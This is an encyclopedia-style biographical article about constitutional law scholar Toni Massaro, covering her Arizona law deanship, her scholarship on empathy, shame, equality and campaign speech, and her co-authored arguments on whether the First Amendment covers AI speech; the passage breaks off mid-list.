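# Toni M. Massaro: constitutional law scholar, former Arizona law dean and writer on AI speech

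## Who is Toni Massaro, and what did she do as a teacher and dean?

Toni M. Massaro is an American constitutional law scholar. She taught at the University of Arizona's James E. Rogers College of Law, in Tucson, from 1989 until she retired in the mid-2020s, and was its dean from 1999 to 2009. Readers interested in artificial intelligence (AI) are most likely to know her for "Siri-ously? Free Speech Rights and Artificial Intelligence", a 2016 law review article she wrote with the law professor Helen Norton. It was one of the early works of legal scholarship on whether the First Amendment, which bars the US government from abridging freedom of speech, could cover speech by a machine. By then Massaro had been teaching law for more than thirty years, and little of her earlier career had involved computers.

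### Training and early posts

Massaro earned her bachelor's degree at Northwestern University in 1977 and her law degree at the College of William and Mary, in Virginia, in 1980. In her final year of law school she was editor-in-chief of the *William and Mary Law Review*. Students run most American law reviews, the journals in which legal academics publish, and the top editorship is coveted. At the time, most women on the journal's executive board became student articles editors. In an oral history that William & Mary Law School has put online, Massaro recalls the sitting editor-in-chief telling her that he assumed she would run for that position. She answered that she would run only for his, and "walked away shaking". She was the second woman to hold the post, after John Lee Darst, who headed the first volume in 1957, although the student newspaper reported that Massaro was the first.

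She practiced law for two years at a Chicago firm, Vedder, Price, Kaufman and Kammholz, and in 1982 became an assistant professor at Washington and Lee University. She joined the University of Florida as a visitor in 1984 and was a full professor there by 1988. Her faculty page, University of Arizona Law's *Toni M. Massaro*, also lists visiting posts at Johann Wolfgang Goethe University in Frankfurt in 1988, the University of North Carolina in the spring of 1989 and Stanford that autumn.

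Massaro's colleague Barbara Atwood recalled in *Dean Toni M. Massaro* (2009) that a friend at Florida called in 1988 to say that an exceptional teacher wanted to move to Arizona. The hiring committee interviewed Massaro, heard her present a paper on the growing use of storytelling in legal argument, and promptly offered her a full professorship. She joined Arizona's law faculty in 1989. A longer curriculum vitae from University of Arizona Law dates the professorship from 1990, perhaps because she spent the autumn of 1989 at Stanford.

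### The deanship, 1999 to 2009

Most of the detail about Massaro's ten years as dean comes from people who were honoring her. Atwood's piece is one of a set of tributes that the *Arizona Law Review*, the college's journal, printed in 2009. The other contributors included a former dean, the university's former president and provost, Massaro's associate dean, and Sandra Day O'Connor, the retired Supreme Court justice, who was then teaching at the college. The contributors give useful and often precise facts, but none set out to find fault. Newspaper coverage was more independent but brief, and the people reporters quoted were also supporters. Published criticism of her deanship is hard to find, but this is only weak evidence that there was nothing to criticize.

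Massaro's predecessor as dean, Joel Seligman, announced in November 1998 that he was leaving. *UA law school appoints first female dean* (Braza, 1999), in the student newspaper, the *Arizona Daily Wildcat*, reported that between 25 and 30 people applied during a six-month national search, and that five of them came for two days of interviews with students, faculty, alumni and administrators. George Davis, the geoscientist who chaired the search committee, said it picked Massaro for her record at the college and her commitment to staying. She was the first woman to lead the college, though Patricia White had become law dean at Arizona State University a few months earlier, in January 1999 (*Law dean to return to teaching*, ASU News).

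When Massaro became dean, she had to decide how to use money that others had raised. In November 1998 an alumnus, James E. Rogers, had brought his total gifts to the college to $115 million, payable over twenty years. Andrews and Ares, in *Dean Toni M. Massaro*, credit the groundwork to Seligman and to the dean before him, E. Thomas Sullivan, with whom Massaro later wrote a book on due process. She told Braza in 1999 that she wanted to hire in border law, tribal law and environmental law, subjects that matter in the Southwest, and to build partnerships with other professions.

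Much of that plan came about. During her term the college set up a master's program in Indigenous peoples law and policy, and later a doctorate. *Dean Toni M. Massaro*, by the university's former president and provost, Likins and Davis, also lists a program on economics, law and the environment and a professorship in water and natural resources. The Rogers Program in Law and Society linked the law college to the departments of anthropology, philosophy, psychology and sociology. It used annual gifts from Rogers to fund small research grants for scholars across the campus.

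The college also hired established professors away from other schools. Andrews and Ares name Carol Rose from Yale, James Anaya from Iowa, Marc Miller from Emory, Jack Chin from Cincinnati, Kirsten Engel from Tulane and Graeme Austin from Auckland. Anaya helped found the Indigenous law program. Miller arrived in 2006 and was dean from 2012 to January 2025, according to the Daniel F. Cracchiolo Law Library's *Dean Marc C. Miller (2012-2025)*. According to the tributes, the Leiter Report, a ranking of law schools, placed Arizona twentieth in the country in 2007 for citations per professor. This shows that the faculty was strong in Massaro's eighth year as dean, but without a comparable figure for 1999, we can't tell how much it had improved.

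The share of alumni who gave to the college rose from 8 percent in 1999 to 12 percent in 2003, the last year for which Andrews and Ares have a figure. Before 2001 no graduating class had given more than $600. A new class gift program raised $25,000 at the start and $57,000 from the class of 2008, with about 70 percent of each class taking part. These sums were small for a law school, and modest beside the Rogers gift, but they came from people just starting their careers, and a habit of giving is worth more to a college over decades than the first gifts.

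State funding, meanwhile, was falling. Scarpinato (2002) reported in *Cuts leave no one untouched* that in January 2002 the university's deans had to cut 3.3 percent from their budgets midway through the academic year, and departments were leaving vacant posts unfilled. Likins and Davis remember Massaro changing "strategic cuts" to "strategic saves", a joke that also described how she wanted colleagues to approach their choices. Private gifts mattered more in such years, which helps explain why so much of the praise for her concerns money.

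The largest physical change was to the college's 1976 complex. The first idea was a separate new building with a modern library, but that cost too much, so Massaro and her colleagues decided to gut the main building and rebuild the inside. The Arizona Daily Star put the cost at $21 million, and the contractor's page, Hensel Phelps' *University of Arizona Law Commons*, gives the area as about 96,000 square feet.

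The school could not teach in the building during the work, so the whole school moved out for fifteen months. Faculty and law review editors worked in the Corleone Apartments, a 48-unit complex that the university was buying in a $5 million deal and planned to turn into graduate housing afterward, the Arizona Daily Star reported. A former restaurant next door became the student center, part of the library moved into a former church, and classes met in a prefabricated hall. The college moved back for the autumn of 2008, on time and under budget, according to Andrews and Ares.

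Massaro helped with the building's design as well as the logistics. In *Dean Toni M. Massaro*, her associate dean, Kavanagh, writes that she gave the architects about a dozen goals in words and drawings. She wanted the student lounge and the law journals' offices moved up from the basement, and small round tables throughout the building instead of long rows of study desks among the library stacks. Kavanagh connects this openness to Massaro's belief in access, explaining that she did not come from a family of professionals and kept in mind students who had never met a lawyer before they enrolled.

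The college's best-known new institution in these years was the William H. Rehnquist Center on the Constitutional Structures of Government. It is named after the Chief Justice, who taught a course on the Supreme Court's history at Arizona from 1993 to 2004 and died in 2005. The center studies the separation of powers, the balance between federal and state government, and the independence of judges. In May 2006 the U.S. Supreme Court (2006) announced that Sally Rider, chief aide to Rehnquist and then to his successor, John Roberts, would be the center's first director, and that it was due to open in the autumn of 2007. The announcement credits the university and does not mention Massaro. The evidence for her role in founding the center comes from the tributes, but several contributors agree on it, including O'Connor in *Dean Toni M. Massaro*. Roberts gave one of the center's lectures in the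 2008–09 academic year, and by 2009 the center was bringing Supreme Court justices to Tucson every year.

In the autumn of 2008, just after the move back, Massaro told faculty, students and alumni that she would step down the following July and return to teaching. Her return to teaching is the only reason on record. She wrote to the college that she remained fully committed to it and that both Tucson and the college were her home. Rogers, the donor, told the Arizona Daily Star that her talent was recruiting and keeping faculty. Her successor, Lawrence Ponoroff, had been dean at Tulane and took over in July 2009, during a recession. Ten years of fundraising had rebuilt the school, but it still needed money. Ponoroff told the Star that the renovation was finished and that the priority now was to raise private money for scholarships, faculty and programs.

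### Titles, retirement and later work

Massaro held the Milton O. Riepe Chair in Constitutional Law, a named professorship, from 1997 to 2022. In 2006 the Arizona Board of Regents, which governs the state's public universities, made her a Regents Professor, its highest academic honor. Likins and Davis give the year as 2007, but the college and the university's other biographies all give 2006.

Massaro has been emerita, the title a retired professor keeps, in the Riepe Chair since 2022. Her curriculum vitae dates her retirement as Regents Professor to 2024, while her faculty page gives May 2025. Both dates might refer to the 2024–25 academic year. The faculty page gives the more exact date, but it is not very reliable because its job list still shows her as holding the Riepe Chair and the Regents Professorship at "present".

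Massaro has retired from teaching but still directs the university's Agnese Nelms Haury Program in Environment and Social Justice, which grew out of a bequest and makes awards for work in those two fields. The program's *Toni Massaro* attributes her interest to respect for Mrs. Haury and a wish to support Mrs. Haury's legacy. Massaro chaired the program's advisory body until 2019 and served as interim director in 2020–21. She then became executive director, in 2021 according to the program's biography of her and in 2022 according to her curriculum vitae. An undated staff page still lists her in that post, and no later appointment was found.

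Massaro also served on a free speech committee of the university and the Board of Regents from 2018 to 2023, and joined the editorial board of the *Journal of Free Speech Law*. She advised the National Institute for Civil Discourse from 2011 to 2014. Since 1999 she has been an elected member of the American Law Institute, a group of lawyers, judges and scholars who draft influential restatements of American law.

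### What she taught, and the law behind it

Massaro kept teaching while she was dean. In *Dean Toni M. Massaro*, the 2008–09 student bar president, who shares her surname but is no relation, describes her constitutional law class as an early-morning elective that students filled anyway, with discussion so demanding that they left as if stepping off a roller coaster. Andrews and Ares recall her signing to a deaf student while she lectured to the rest of the class. Her curriculum vitae lists nine teacher of the year awards, the first for 1987–88, when she was still at Florida, and the latest for 2023–24.

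Her courses there are Constitutional Law I, Freedom of Expression, and Equal Protection and the Structure of Civil Liberties and Rights. They cover most of the legal background to her writing on AI.

The First Amendment restrains only the government. A public university such as Arizona must therefore obey it when disciplining a student for a speech, while a private company can delete a customer's post without violating it.

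Lawyers distinguish coverage from protection. Speech is covered if a law restricting it must pass a First Amendment test, and it is protected if the law fails that test. Competitors use words when they agree to fix prices, but their agreement is not covered because courts apply no First Amendment test to the ban on price-fixing. Music at an outdoor concert is covered, but a city may cap the volume if the cap passes the test.

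Strict scrutiny requires the government to have a compelling reason for a law and to draw the law narrowly to serve it. Courts generally apply this test to laws that single out speech for its content, and most such laws fail. Intermediate scrutiny requires an important reason and a reasonably close fit between the law and that reason, and many laws survive it.

Due process and equal protection are separate guarantees. The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments forbid government from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. Courts read this to require fair procedures. Under the doctrine of substantive due process, they also read it to protect some liberties that the Constitution does not list. Equal protection limits the grounds on which government may treat people differently. The level of scrutiny varies here too, with courts applying strict scrutiny to distinctions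 by race and intermediate scrutiny to distinctions by sex.

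## What did Massaro write about before turning to AI?

Massaro's first articles were about trials. The first one listed on her University of Arizona curriculum vitae, from 1985, is about expert testimony on rape trauma syndrome, a pattern of reactions that psychologists had described in rape survivors. In a 1986 article on how lawyers select juries, she argued that a fair jury needs to include the defendant's peers, because people differ in how well they can understand one another's lives. She called that capacity empathy, and her best-documented early essay, from 1989, is about its limits.

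### Law and emotion

In the late 1980s, some American legal scholars wanted judges to pay less attention to abstract rules and more to the people in front of them. Lynne Henderson, in *Legality and Empathy* (1987), rejected the assumption that law and empathy exclude each other. Others urged lawyers to tell stories so that judges would grasp, for example, what segregation does to a child. Massaro (1989) responded to these scholars in *Empathy, Legal Storytelling, and the Rule of Law*, an essay in a *Michigan Law Review* symposium on legal storytelling.

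Massaro liked the results these writers wanted but doubted that empathy would produce them. Psychologists use the word to mean feeling another person's distress. A therapist can see a patient many times in private and never has to pass judgment. A judge has short encounters in open court with several parties, some of them companies or government agencies, and may meet only their lawyers. Even a judge who feels for both sides must decide between them.

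Henderson's main examples were *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), in which the Supreme Court ended "separate but equal" schools, and *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986), in which it upheld Georgia's law against sodomy. She treated *Brown* as a breakthrough of empathy and *Hardwick* as a failure of it. Massaro replied that routine constitutional analysis could explain either decision. She argued that empathy could even support *Hardwick* if a judge felt it for people disturbed by homosexuality, because "a homophobic story is told by a human being too". In her view, critics needed principles, such as individual autonomy and limits on the state's power over private life, to show that the decision was wrong.

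She also denied that strict rules make law heartless, citing rape trials as evidence. Judges had long applied an open-ended standard, "relevance", and had admitted evidence about a woman's sexual history with other men. Legislatures responded with rape shield statutes, which exclude most of that evidence. By taking discretion away from judges, these laws gave women a fairer hearing. Massaro concluded that firm rules may matter most to the people judges understand least. In a footnote, she asked whether law students or faculty would favor a rule that let a single faculty judge dismiss any student for "cause", as that judge saw it.

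The rape shield example is persuasive, but it shows only that some rules help. Massaro conceded this, writing that strict rules can perpetuate injustice and that every just legal system needs discretion. Her own proposal was modest and, she admitted, vague. She wanted procedures that would make judges and legislators regularly re-examine the lines that law draws. She concluded that stories and feelings might offer guidance but were not enough on their own.

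In 1991 she turned to another emotion. Some judges had begun to sentence offenders to wear signs in public or to advertise their convictions in other ways. Massaro (1991), in *Shame, Culture, and American Criminal Law*, drew on psychology and anthropology to ask when such penalties work. From the cultures she studied, she derived five conditions:

- The offender belongs to an identifiable group, such as a close-knit religious or ethnic community.
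- The penalty lowers the offender's standing in that group, which means that its members agree with the court about what is humiliating.
- The group learns of the penalty and withdraws from the offender.
- The offender fears that withdrawal.
- The offender has some way to regain the group's esteem, unless the offense is grave enough to justify permanent exile or demotion.

A drunk driver in a large city who has to put a sign on his car might meet none of these conditions. The strangers who read the sign do not know him, and his friends may not think less of him. In the 1989 essay Massaro had described Americans as people who share no single religion or concept of justice, and in such a country the first two conditions will often not be met. She returned to the subject in *The Meanings of Shame* (1997), where she disputed some cultural critics' claim that Americans had become shameless and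 warned against basing legal reforms on it.

In *Constitutional Literacy* (1993), Massaro considered what schools should teach everyone in what she called a multicultural nation, and proposed knowledge of the Constitution as the core curriculum.

### Equality and due process

Massaro wrote about gay rights in the 1990s, when *Hardwick* was still the law. Lawyers who challenged antigay laws usually relied on free speech, privacy or equal protection, hoping to persuade a court to apply strict scrutiny. Massaro (1996), in *Gay Rights, Thick and Thin*, called these doctrines "thick" and recommended a "thin" one instead, rational basis review. This is the least demanding test in constitutional law, requiring only that a law be rationally related to a legitimate government purpose.

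Massaro chose the test that governments nearly always pass partly because she thought thick doctrines were loose enough that an unsympathetic judge could still rule against gay plaintiffs. She attributed such rulings to hostility toward homosexuality and ignorance about sexuality, not to the logic of the doctrine. In 1989 she had similarly blamed the outcome in *Hardwick* on antipathy in the heterosexual majority. Thick arguments could also hurt the people who made them. A group that seeks strict scrutiny under equal protection has usually had to define itself, often by a trait that its members cannot change, and the definition can then exclude people or be used against them. A thin argument avoids defining homosexuality and needs little change in existing doctrine. It also makes the government answer what Massaro considered the central question: "What is wrong with homosexuality?"

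She could point to a recent success in *Romer v. Evans*, decided six months before her article appeared. Colorado's voters had approved a state constitutional amendment that barred state and local governments from protecting gay people against discrimination. The Supreme Court struck it down because it failed even rational basis review.

Later victories relied only in part on the approach she recommended. The Court overruled *Hardwick* in *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), and in *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015) it required states to let same-sex couples marry. It based both decisions mainly on the liberty that the due process clause protects, which is closer to the thick arguments she had warned about. Massaro's advice was sound for a lawyer facing the courts of 1996, but she did not foresee how far those courts would change.

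Massaro also had a long-standing interest in substantive due process, the doctrine behind *Lawrence* and *Obergefell*. She wrote articles on it in 1998 and 2011, and in 2013 she and E. Thomas Sullivan published *The Arc of Due Process in American Constitutional Law*, on the doctrine's development. Due process is the Constitution's main safeguard against arbitrary decisions by officials, so the book shares a theme with her 1989 warning that "official discretion is dangerous".

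### Public employees and hate speech

Massaro's first article on free speech was "Significant Silences" (1987), about people who work for the government. Their employer must obey the First Amendment, but it also has to run an office. In *Connick v. Myers* (1983) the Supreme Court had sharply limited the criticism that employees could safely make at work by holding that most complaints about internal management do not concern the public. The title presumably refers to employees who keep quiet to keep their jobs. The Court went further in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), holding that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties, even if the same words would be protected when spoken by a citizen.

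Hate speech brought her interests in equality and expression into conflict. Matsuda (1989), in *Public Response to Racist Speech*, proposed criminal and administrative penalties for racist speech, and thanked Massaro among others for reading drafts. In her essay on empathy for the same symposium, Massaro responded briefly that making it a crime to tell any story silences the voice that tells it. She argued that someone has to decide which voices the law should favor, and that appealing to the victim's story cannot settle the matter because the speaker has a story too. She did not conclude that such a law would be wrong.

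She discussed the problem at length in "Equality and Freedom of Expression: The Hate Speech Dilemma", written for *Free Speech and Religious, Racial, and Sexual Harassment*, a 1991 symposium in the William & Mary Law Review, which she had edited as a student. The constitutional theorist Robert Post wrote the next article in the symposium. According to Tsesis (2014), Post considered open public discussion so important to democracy that racist speech within it should be immune from regulation. In a 1993 essay, Massaro examined his ideas and those of Owen Fiss, a Yale professor who was more willing to let government regulate speech to enrich public debate.

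### Foreign speakers after Citizens United

In *Foreign nationals, electoral spending, and the First Amendment* (2011), Massaro asked whether government may limit election spending by foreigners when it could not limit the same spending by Americans. The article is typical of her work in that she made a strong legal argument and then predicted the Supreme Court would reject it.

The argument begins with *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), in which the Supreme Court held that government may limit contributions to candidates because a large gift can corrupt the recipient. The Court applied strict scrutiny to limits on independent spending, such as buying an advertisement without coordinating with a candidate, because it saw no comparable risk of corruption. It also rejected equalizing the strength of different voices as a reason for limits. Two years later it extended this reasoning to corporate spending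 on ballot measures.

The Court then departed from its earlier approach in *Austin v. Michigan Chamber of Commerce* (1990), upholding a limit on corporate spending in candidate elections and reasoning that great corporate wealth could distort them. Massaro noted that this was hard to reconcile with *Buckley*, where the Court had rejected a similar concern about unequal voices.

In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Court resolved the conflict by overruling *Austin*, five votes to four. It held that corporations and unions may spend their general funds on advertisements that call for a candidate's election or defeat, as long as they act independently of the candidate. The majority objected to laws that allow only some speakers to speak. It also relied on listeners' interests, reasoning that voters need information from many sources and can judge for themselves how much to trust each one.

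Federal law already barred foreign nationals from contributing to candidates and from funding political action committees, but exempted permanent residents and the American subsidiaries of foreign companies. After the decision, some critics wanted Congress to extend the restrictions to companies more than 20 percent foreign-owned. The majority had expressly left open whether restrictions on foreign speakers were constitutional, but Justice John Paul Stevens warned in dissent that its reasoning had weakened the case for them.

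Massaro thought the reasoning in *Citizens United* undercut restrictions on foreign spending. If a speaker's identity does not matter, a foreign speaker's nationality is no reason to silence it. If independent spending does not corrupt candidates, foreign independent spending should not corrupt them either. And if voters can see through a domestic oil company's advertisement, they can presumably see through a foreign one's. A writer in The New Republic likewise found that each of the many good reasons to bar foreign spending conflicted with *Citizens United*.

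She found further support in *McDonald v. City of Chicago* (2010), in which the Court applied the right to bear arms against the states. The connection is probably the wording of the Fourteenth Amendment. Most of the justices in the majority relied on its due process clause, which protects any "person", instead of a neighboring clause that protects "citizens".

Even so, Massaro expected the Court to uphold the restrictions, because a ruling for foreign spenders would be very unpopular and the justices had relaxed First Amendment rules before when national security was at stake. To do so here, she wrote, they would have to ignore the logic of *Citizens United* and their own praise for the sophistication of American voters. A brief response on Election Law Blog, run by the election law scholar Richard Hasen, disagreed with her about whether foreigners should be allowed to spend in American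 elections but agreed about what the Court would do.

They were right. Within months, a federal court upheld the ban on foreign spending in *Bluman v. FEC*, and the Supreme Court affirmed the decision without an opinion in January 2012. According to vLex's *Supreme Court Affirms Ban On Campaign Contributions And Independent Expenditures*, the lower court found a compelling interest in limiting foreign citizens' part in American self-government. *Citizens United* had seemed to rule out justifications that, like this one, depend on who the speaker is. *Contextualizing Corruption*, a later article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, instead defends the result on the ground that foreign spending could corrupt officeholders.

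Massaro also predicted that restrictions would not keep foreign money out, since modern communications gave foreigners many other ways to reach voters. This prediction has held up as well, partly because the *Bluman* court read the ban narrowly, so that it covers only messages for or against a candidate. Foreign nationals and even foreign governments can still spend unlimited sums on issue advocacy, and can do so anonymously, as Martin (2026) explains in *Regulating Foreign Political Advocacy*. Some U.S. jurisdictions have tried to go further. In 2020 Seattle barred companies from spending on local elections if one foreign national owned 1 percent of the company or foreign nationals together owned 5 percent. A *Virginia Law Review* note, *Foreign-Influence Laws*, concludes that such laws are unconstitutional because shareholders have little power over a company's political decisions.

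Massaro suggested that Congress would do better to demand transparency and accuracy in campaign messages than to restrict particular speakers. She did not expect too much from this either, because the Constitution protects anonymous political speech and nobody knew how much disclosure changes votes. She returned to the idea that a speaker's identity should not matter when she wrote about nonhuman speakers.

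### Civility and the search for a single theory

In the introduction to the 2011 article, Massaro asked judges to rely on "plausible, not romantic, notions" of how voters and officials think. Her next major article on speech took up that challenge. On January 8, 2011, a gunman in Tucson, where she taught, had killed six people and seriously wounded others, including Congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords. Many people called for more civil political debate, and others immediately objected on constitutional, political and practical grounds. In *Freedom of Speech, Liberal Democracy, and Emerging Evidence on Civility* (2012), Massaro and the sociologist Robin Stryker found none of these objections strong enough to defeat efforts to encourage civility. They thought it more important to ask whether and how incivility affects democratic engagement, a question for social science as much as for law. A campaign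 for civility also differs from a legal ban on rude speech because it doesn't require a law that a court would have to review.

By 2014 Massaro was skeptical of attempts to bring free speech law under one principle. *Tread on Me!* called the doctrine "an analytical and theoretical morass". She blamed the subject itself, because people express themselves in almost everything they do, and government regulates that activity in too many ways for a simple summary. Yet courts and scholars kept looking for a single theory. Her earlier subjects show the difficulty, since a rule that fits a public employee's complaint about her manager is little help to a judge deciding a case about a foreign company's campaign advertisement.

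She took the article's epigraph from *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), in which the Supreme Court held that public schools could not force students to salute the flag. The case is a foundation of the law on compelled speech, meaning speech the government requires someone to make or carry. In the epigraph, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that if the Constitution has any "fixed star", it is that no official may dictate what citizens must believe or make them profess it.

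## How did Massaro and Helen Norton come to write about AI speech, and what did they argue?

In 2011 Massaro asked whether free speech law gave government any good reason to treat foreign speakers differently from American ones. By November 2015 she was asking a similar question about nonhuman speakers.

Her co-author was Helen Norton, a constitutional scholar at the University of Colorado School of Law. Several of Norton's earlier articles were about what audiences need to know. In 2008 she described how people use the source of a message to judge whether to believe it, and in 2012 she wrote about political speakers who hide who is paying for their message.

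### From a draft to a handbook chapter

The draft drew attention well before it was published. On November 20, 2015, the blog A Plebe's Site discussed it in *Free Speech and AIs* and quoted a summary from the Wall Street Journal's Law Blog. Massaro and Norton presented the paper on April 2, 2016, at We Robot, an annual conference on robots and the law. The University of Miami School of Law's announcement, *Helen Norton and Toni Massaro on 'Siriously?'*, lists Margot Kaminski, another law professor, as the discussant.

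In their conference abstract, Massaro and Norton asked whether the First Amendment would ever "protect" AI speech. In the finished article, *Siri-ously?*, published that autumn in the *Northwestern University Law Review*, they changed "protect" to "cover" (Massaro and Norton, 2016). This is a weaker claim, since covered speech is not always protected.

Kaminski joined Massaro and Norton as co-author of the sequel, *Siri-ously 2.0* (2017), published in the *Minnesota Law Review*, which expanded the argument and answered objections to it. Massaro and Norton also wrote *Artificial intelligence and the First Amendment* (2018), a 22-page chapter in a handbook edited by Woodrow Barfield and Ugo Pagallo.

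This record shows the order of events but not the reasons for them. In their abstracts, the authors explain what they hoped the work would achieve, but not who proposed the subject or why they teamed up. Massaro's article on foreign speakers is a plausible starting point, because she found in it that *Citizens United* left little room for rules based on a speaker's identity, but the connection is an inference.

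### The argument

Most software has identifiable people behind it, so if a city banned a navigation app's directions, a court could ask whether the company or its programmers were speaking. Massaro and Norton were interested in a harder case, in which a machine communicates without a "locatable and accountable human creator". They meant strong AI, or hypothetical machines that can actually think.

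They began with the reasons for protecting speech. Positive theories of free speech justify protecting it by the good it does, and most of them focus on the benefits to listeners. In *Robotic Speakers and Human Listeners*, a short 2018 essay that restates the joint argument, Norton writes that speech helps people govern themselves, exposes them to ideas and knowledge, and informs their choices about their own lives. A voter who reads a clear explanation of a ballot measure gets these benefits whether a journalist or a machine wrote it.

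Negative theories protect speech because government cannot be trusted with the power to control it. That power is equally dangerous whether an official bans criticism of the governor by a machine or by a newspaper, and the motive may be the same in both cases.

Supreme Court doctrine draws on both kinds of theory. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, from the Washington think tank AEI, gives two examples of the Court protecting listeners. In *Virginia Pharmacy* (1976), the Court protected advertisements for prescription drug prices because the public had a right to accurate information about them. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda mailed from abroad. Corporations also have speech rights, although they, like AI, are not human.

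Massaro and Norton concluded that current theory and doctrine pose "surprisingly few barriers" to covering the speech of a strong AI. They argued that the usual reasons for protecting speech give a court little basis for refusing coverage, though they did not find a rule that requires it.

The blogger who discussed their draft on A Plebe's Site in 2015 objected to the emphasis on listeners. He argued that a right to listen can only derive from a right to speak, because if government can silence the speaker, there is nothing left to hear. *Lamont* is a good answer, because the Court decided it on the rights of the Americans who were to receive the mail, without needing to find that the foreign senders had any rights.

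### The exception for speaker autonomy

One positive theory is an exception. In this theory, speech is valuable because it lets people express themselves and direct their own lives. A diary that nobody reads would therefore still deserve protection, but a machine with no self to express would have no claim to protection, however useful its output.

Massaro and her co-authors replied that a strong AI might one day show enough signs of personhood to qualify even under a theory centered on speakers. They also predicted that as AI speech became more common and more valuable, supporters of this theory would have to define more carefully which speakers it includes.

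In *Could There Be Free Speech for Electronic Sheep*, Bartow (2017) reviewed the second article for Jotwell, a website where law professors recommend new scholarship. She enjoyed it and thought its central claim rang true. But it made her miss the late C. Edwin Baker, who had argued passionately that the First Amendment exists to promote human liberty. She wrote that Baker would have challenged the authors to put that liberty at the center of the law.

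If Baker was right about the purpose of free speech, the exception is the main case and the theories that favor AI are secondary. Massaro and her co-authors could reply that the courts have not followed him. That is a strong reply about current law, which is all they claimed to describe, but it does not answer Baker's view of what the law ought to be.

The authors also considered whether a speaker needs feelings. According to the Jotwell review, they noted that free speech law pays little attention to emotion, since it protects cruel and racist speech despite the emotional damage it does. Massaro had written about emotion and law before, arguing in 1989 that empathy could not replace legal principles.

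The authors would exclude animals, such as talking parrots, from free speech coverage because, unlike computers, they are not meant to serve people's need for information. Defamation is a harder problem. A public official who sues over a false statement must usually prove that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly ignored the truth, and it is unclear how a machine could do either. The authors suggested that courts might treat an AI speaker as a dependent legal person, and noted that an AI found liable could be unplugged. That would stop the falsehoods but not compensate the person they had harmed.

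### A claim about the law

Massaro and colleagues began the abstract of their 2017 article by saying that the First Amendment "may protect" speech by strong AI. They added that this was "not a claim about the state of technology" and that it was far from clear whether strong AI would ever exist. They used an imaginary speaker to examine existing law and found a "surprising lack of humanness at its core". Massaro and Norton had also written in 2016 that thinking about these outcomes might lead people to reconsider the theory and doctrine behind them.

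Later writers have sometimes dropped these qualifications. *AI & Freedom of Speech*, a paper posted in March 2026, summarizes the two articles as arguing that AI-generated speech "is protected" under the First Amendment. This summary presents a possibility as a conclusion and extends it from machines that think to any system that generates text.

A fairer criticism in the same paper is that the articles did not fully anticipate large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Since 2017, AI has advanced from voice assistants that handled simple requests to systems that write convincingly human prose, hold long conversations and carry out complex tasks with little supervision. People still dispute whether any of these systems think.

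That dispute matters less to the argument than the term "strong AI" suggests. Massaro and Norton expected the hard case to come when machines were so independent that nobody could attribute their words to a person. It is already difficult to say who authored a language model's words, even though companies build the models and people prompt them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* describes a hypothetical man who tells an AI agent only to "take down" politicians who want to regulate AI. The agent then chooses the targets, the words, the images and where to publish them. A state that banned such campaigning would face much the same question Massaro and Norton asked, and nobody would have to decide whether the agent can think.

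Barthold (2026) also focuses on listeners in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that Americans' right to receive information already protects the output of today's AI systems. He also argues that AI companies make expressive choices when they select training data and limit what a model will produce.

Kaminski and Jones (2024) later argued in *Constructing AI Speech* that whether AI-generated content "disrupts" the law is the wrong question to ask.

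### How the same interests support regulation

Massaro and Norton argued in 2016 that if speech is covered for the sake of its listeners, government may also be able to regulate it for their benefit. This distinguishes their position from a simple case for AI rights.

Norton drew on two areas where the law already works this way. The First Amendment covers commercial advertising because consumers benefit from accurate information, so government may ban false or misleading advertisements outright. Other restrictions on advertising must pass intermediate scrutiny. Government can also sometimes bar doctors and other professionals from giving clients harmful or inaccurate advice, and require them to disclose certain facts. She thought government could likewise regulate robotic speech to protect listeners from deception, coercion and discrimination.

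Norton was responding to *Robotica*, a book in which Ronald Collins and David Skover argued that robotic speech deserves coverage because listeners find it useful. She agreed that it can be useful but pointed out that listeners' interests conflict. Internet trolls enjoy abuse because it upsets its targets, so counting satisfied listeners can hide the harm. When speech is easy to produce in large amounts, it is also easier to deceive people, as when Russian bots spread propaganda during the 2016 election.

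Norton proposed letting government require truthful disclosure that a message comes from a robot. If a state made every automated account label its posts, the law would compel speech, which usually makes courts suspicious. Under Norton's approach, a court would ask how the label affects readers. They rely on the source of a message to judge its quality, and the label leaves them free to read the post. The Supreme Court has repeatedly upheld laws requiring campaign contributors and speakers to identify themselves, although it is skeptical of most other limits on campaign speech.

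Norton made an exception for speakers such as whistleblowers, who might stay silent without anonymity and whose speech can benefit listeners. A badly drafted law requiring labels on bots could expose a person who uses one to publish evidence of official misconduct. Requiring only the word "automated", and not the owner's name, would avoid most of this problem. In 2011, Massaro had herself recommended more transparency in campaigns.

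In her Jotwell review, Bartow doubted that courts could apply such rules well. She thought special limits on AI speech tended toward content-based distinctions, which usually bring strict scrutiny. She also called the regulation of commercial speech a "thorny, confusing doctrinal morass" and noted that the authors did not explain why courts would do better with AI. Massaro had made a similar complaint in 2014, when she called free speech doctrine as a whole a morass.

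Constitutional scholar Alexander Tsesis raised a related worry in *The Declaration In the Age of General Purpose AI*, a 2026 Stanford Law School podcast. He warned that treating language models as protected speakers could force courts to apply strict scrutiny to ordinary rules, including labeling requirements for synthetic content. Norton's proposal would fail if he is right.

The history of commercial speech partly supports Tsesis. Norton acknowledged that the Court created the doctrine to serve consumers, and that companies now use it to attack privacy laws and disclosure requirements. She hoped that AI would lead courts to focus on listeners again. But AI could equally give companies another way to use listeners' rights to challenge rules written for listeners' benefit.

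### The objection that nobody is speaking

Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, challenged an earlier step in the argument. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston who also advises the Center for AI Safety, was concerned with laws meant to prevent catastrophes, such as an AI system helping someone make a pandemic virus. Such laws would have to limit what AI systems produce, and he argued that the most effective ones would struggle to survive in court if that output is protected speech.

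His answer is that when a chatbot produces text, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. He reaches it by ruling out each possible speaker:

- **The developer.** Companies build these systems to be able to express almost anything, including opinions that the developers reject. A child's words are not her parents' speech, and in his view the relationship here is similar.
- **The user.** People ask a chatbot questions because they want something they have not already thought of.
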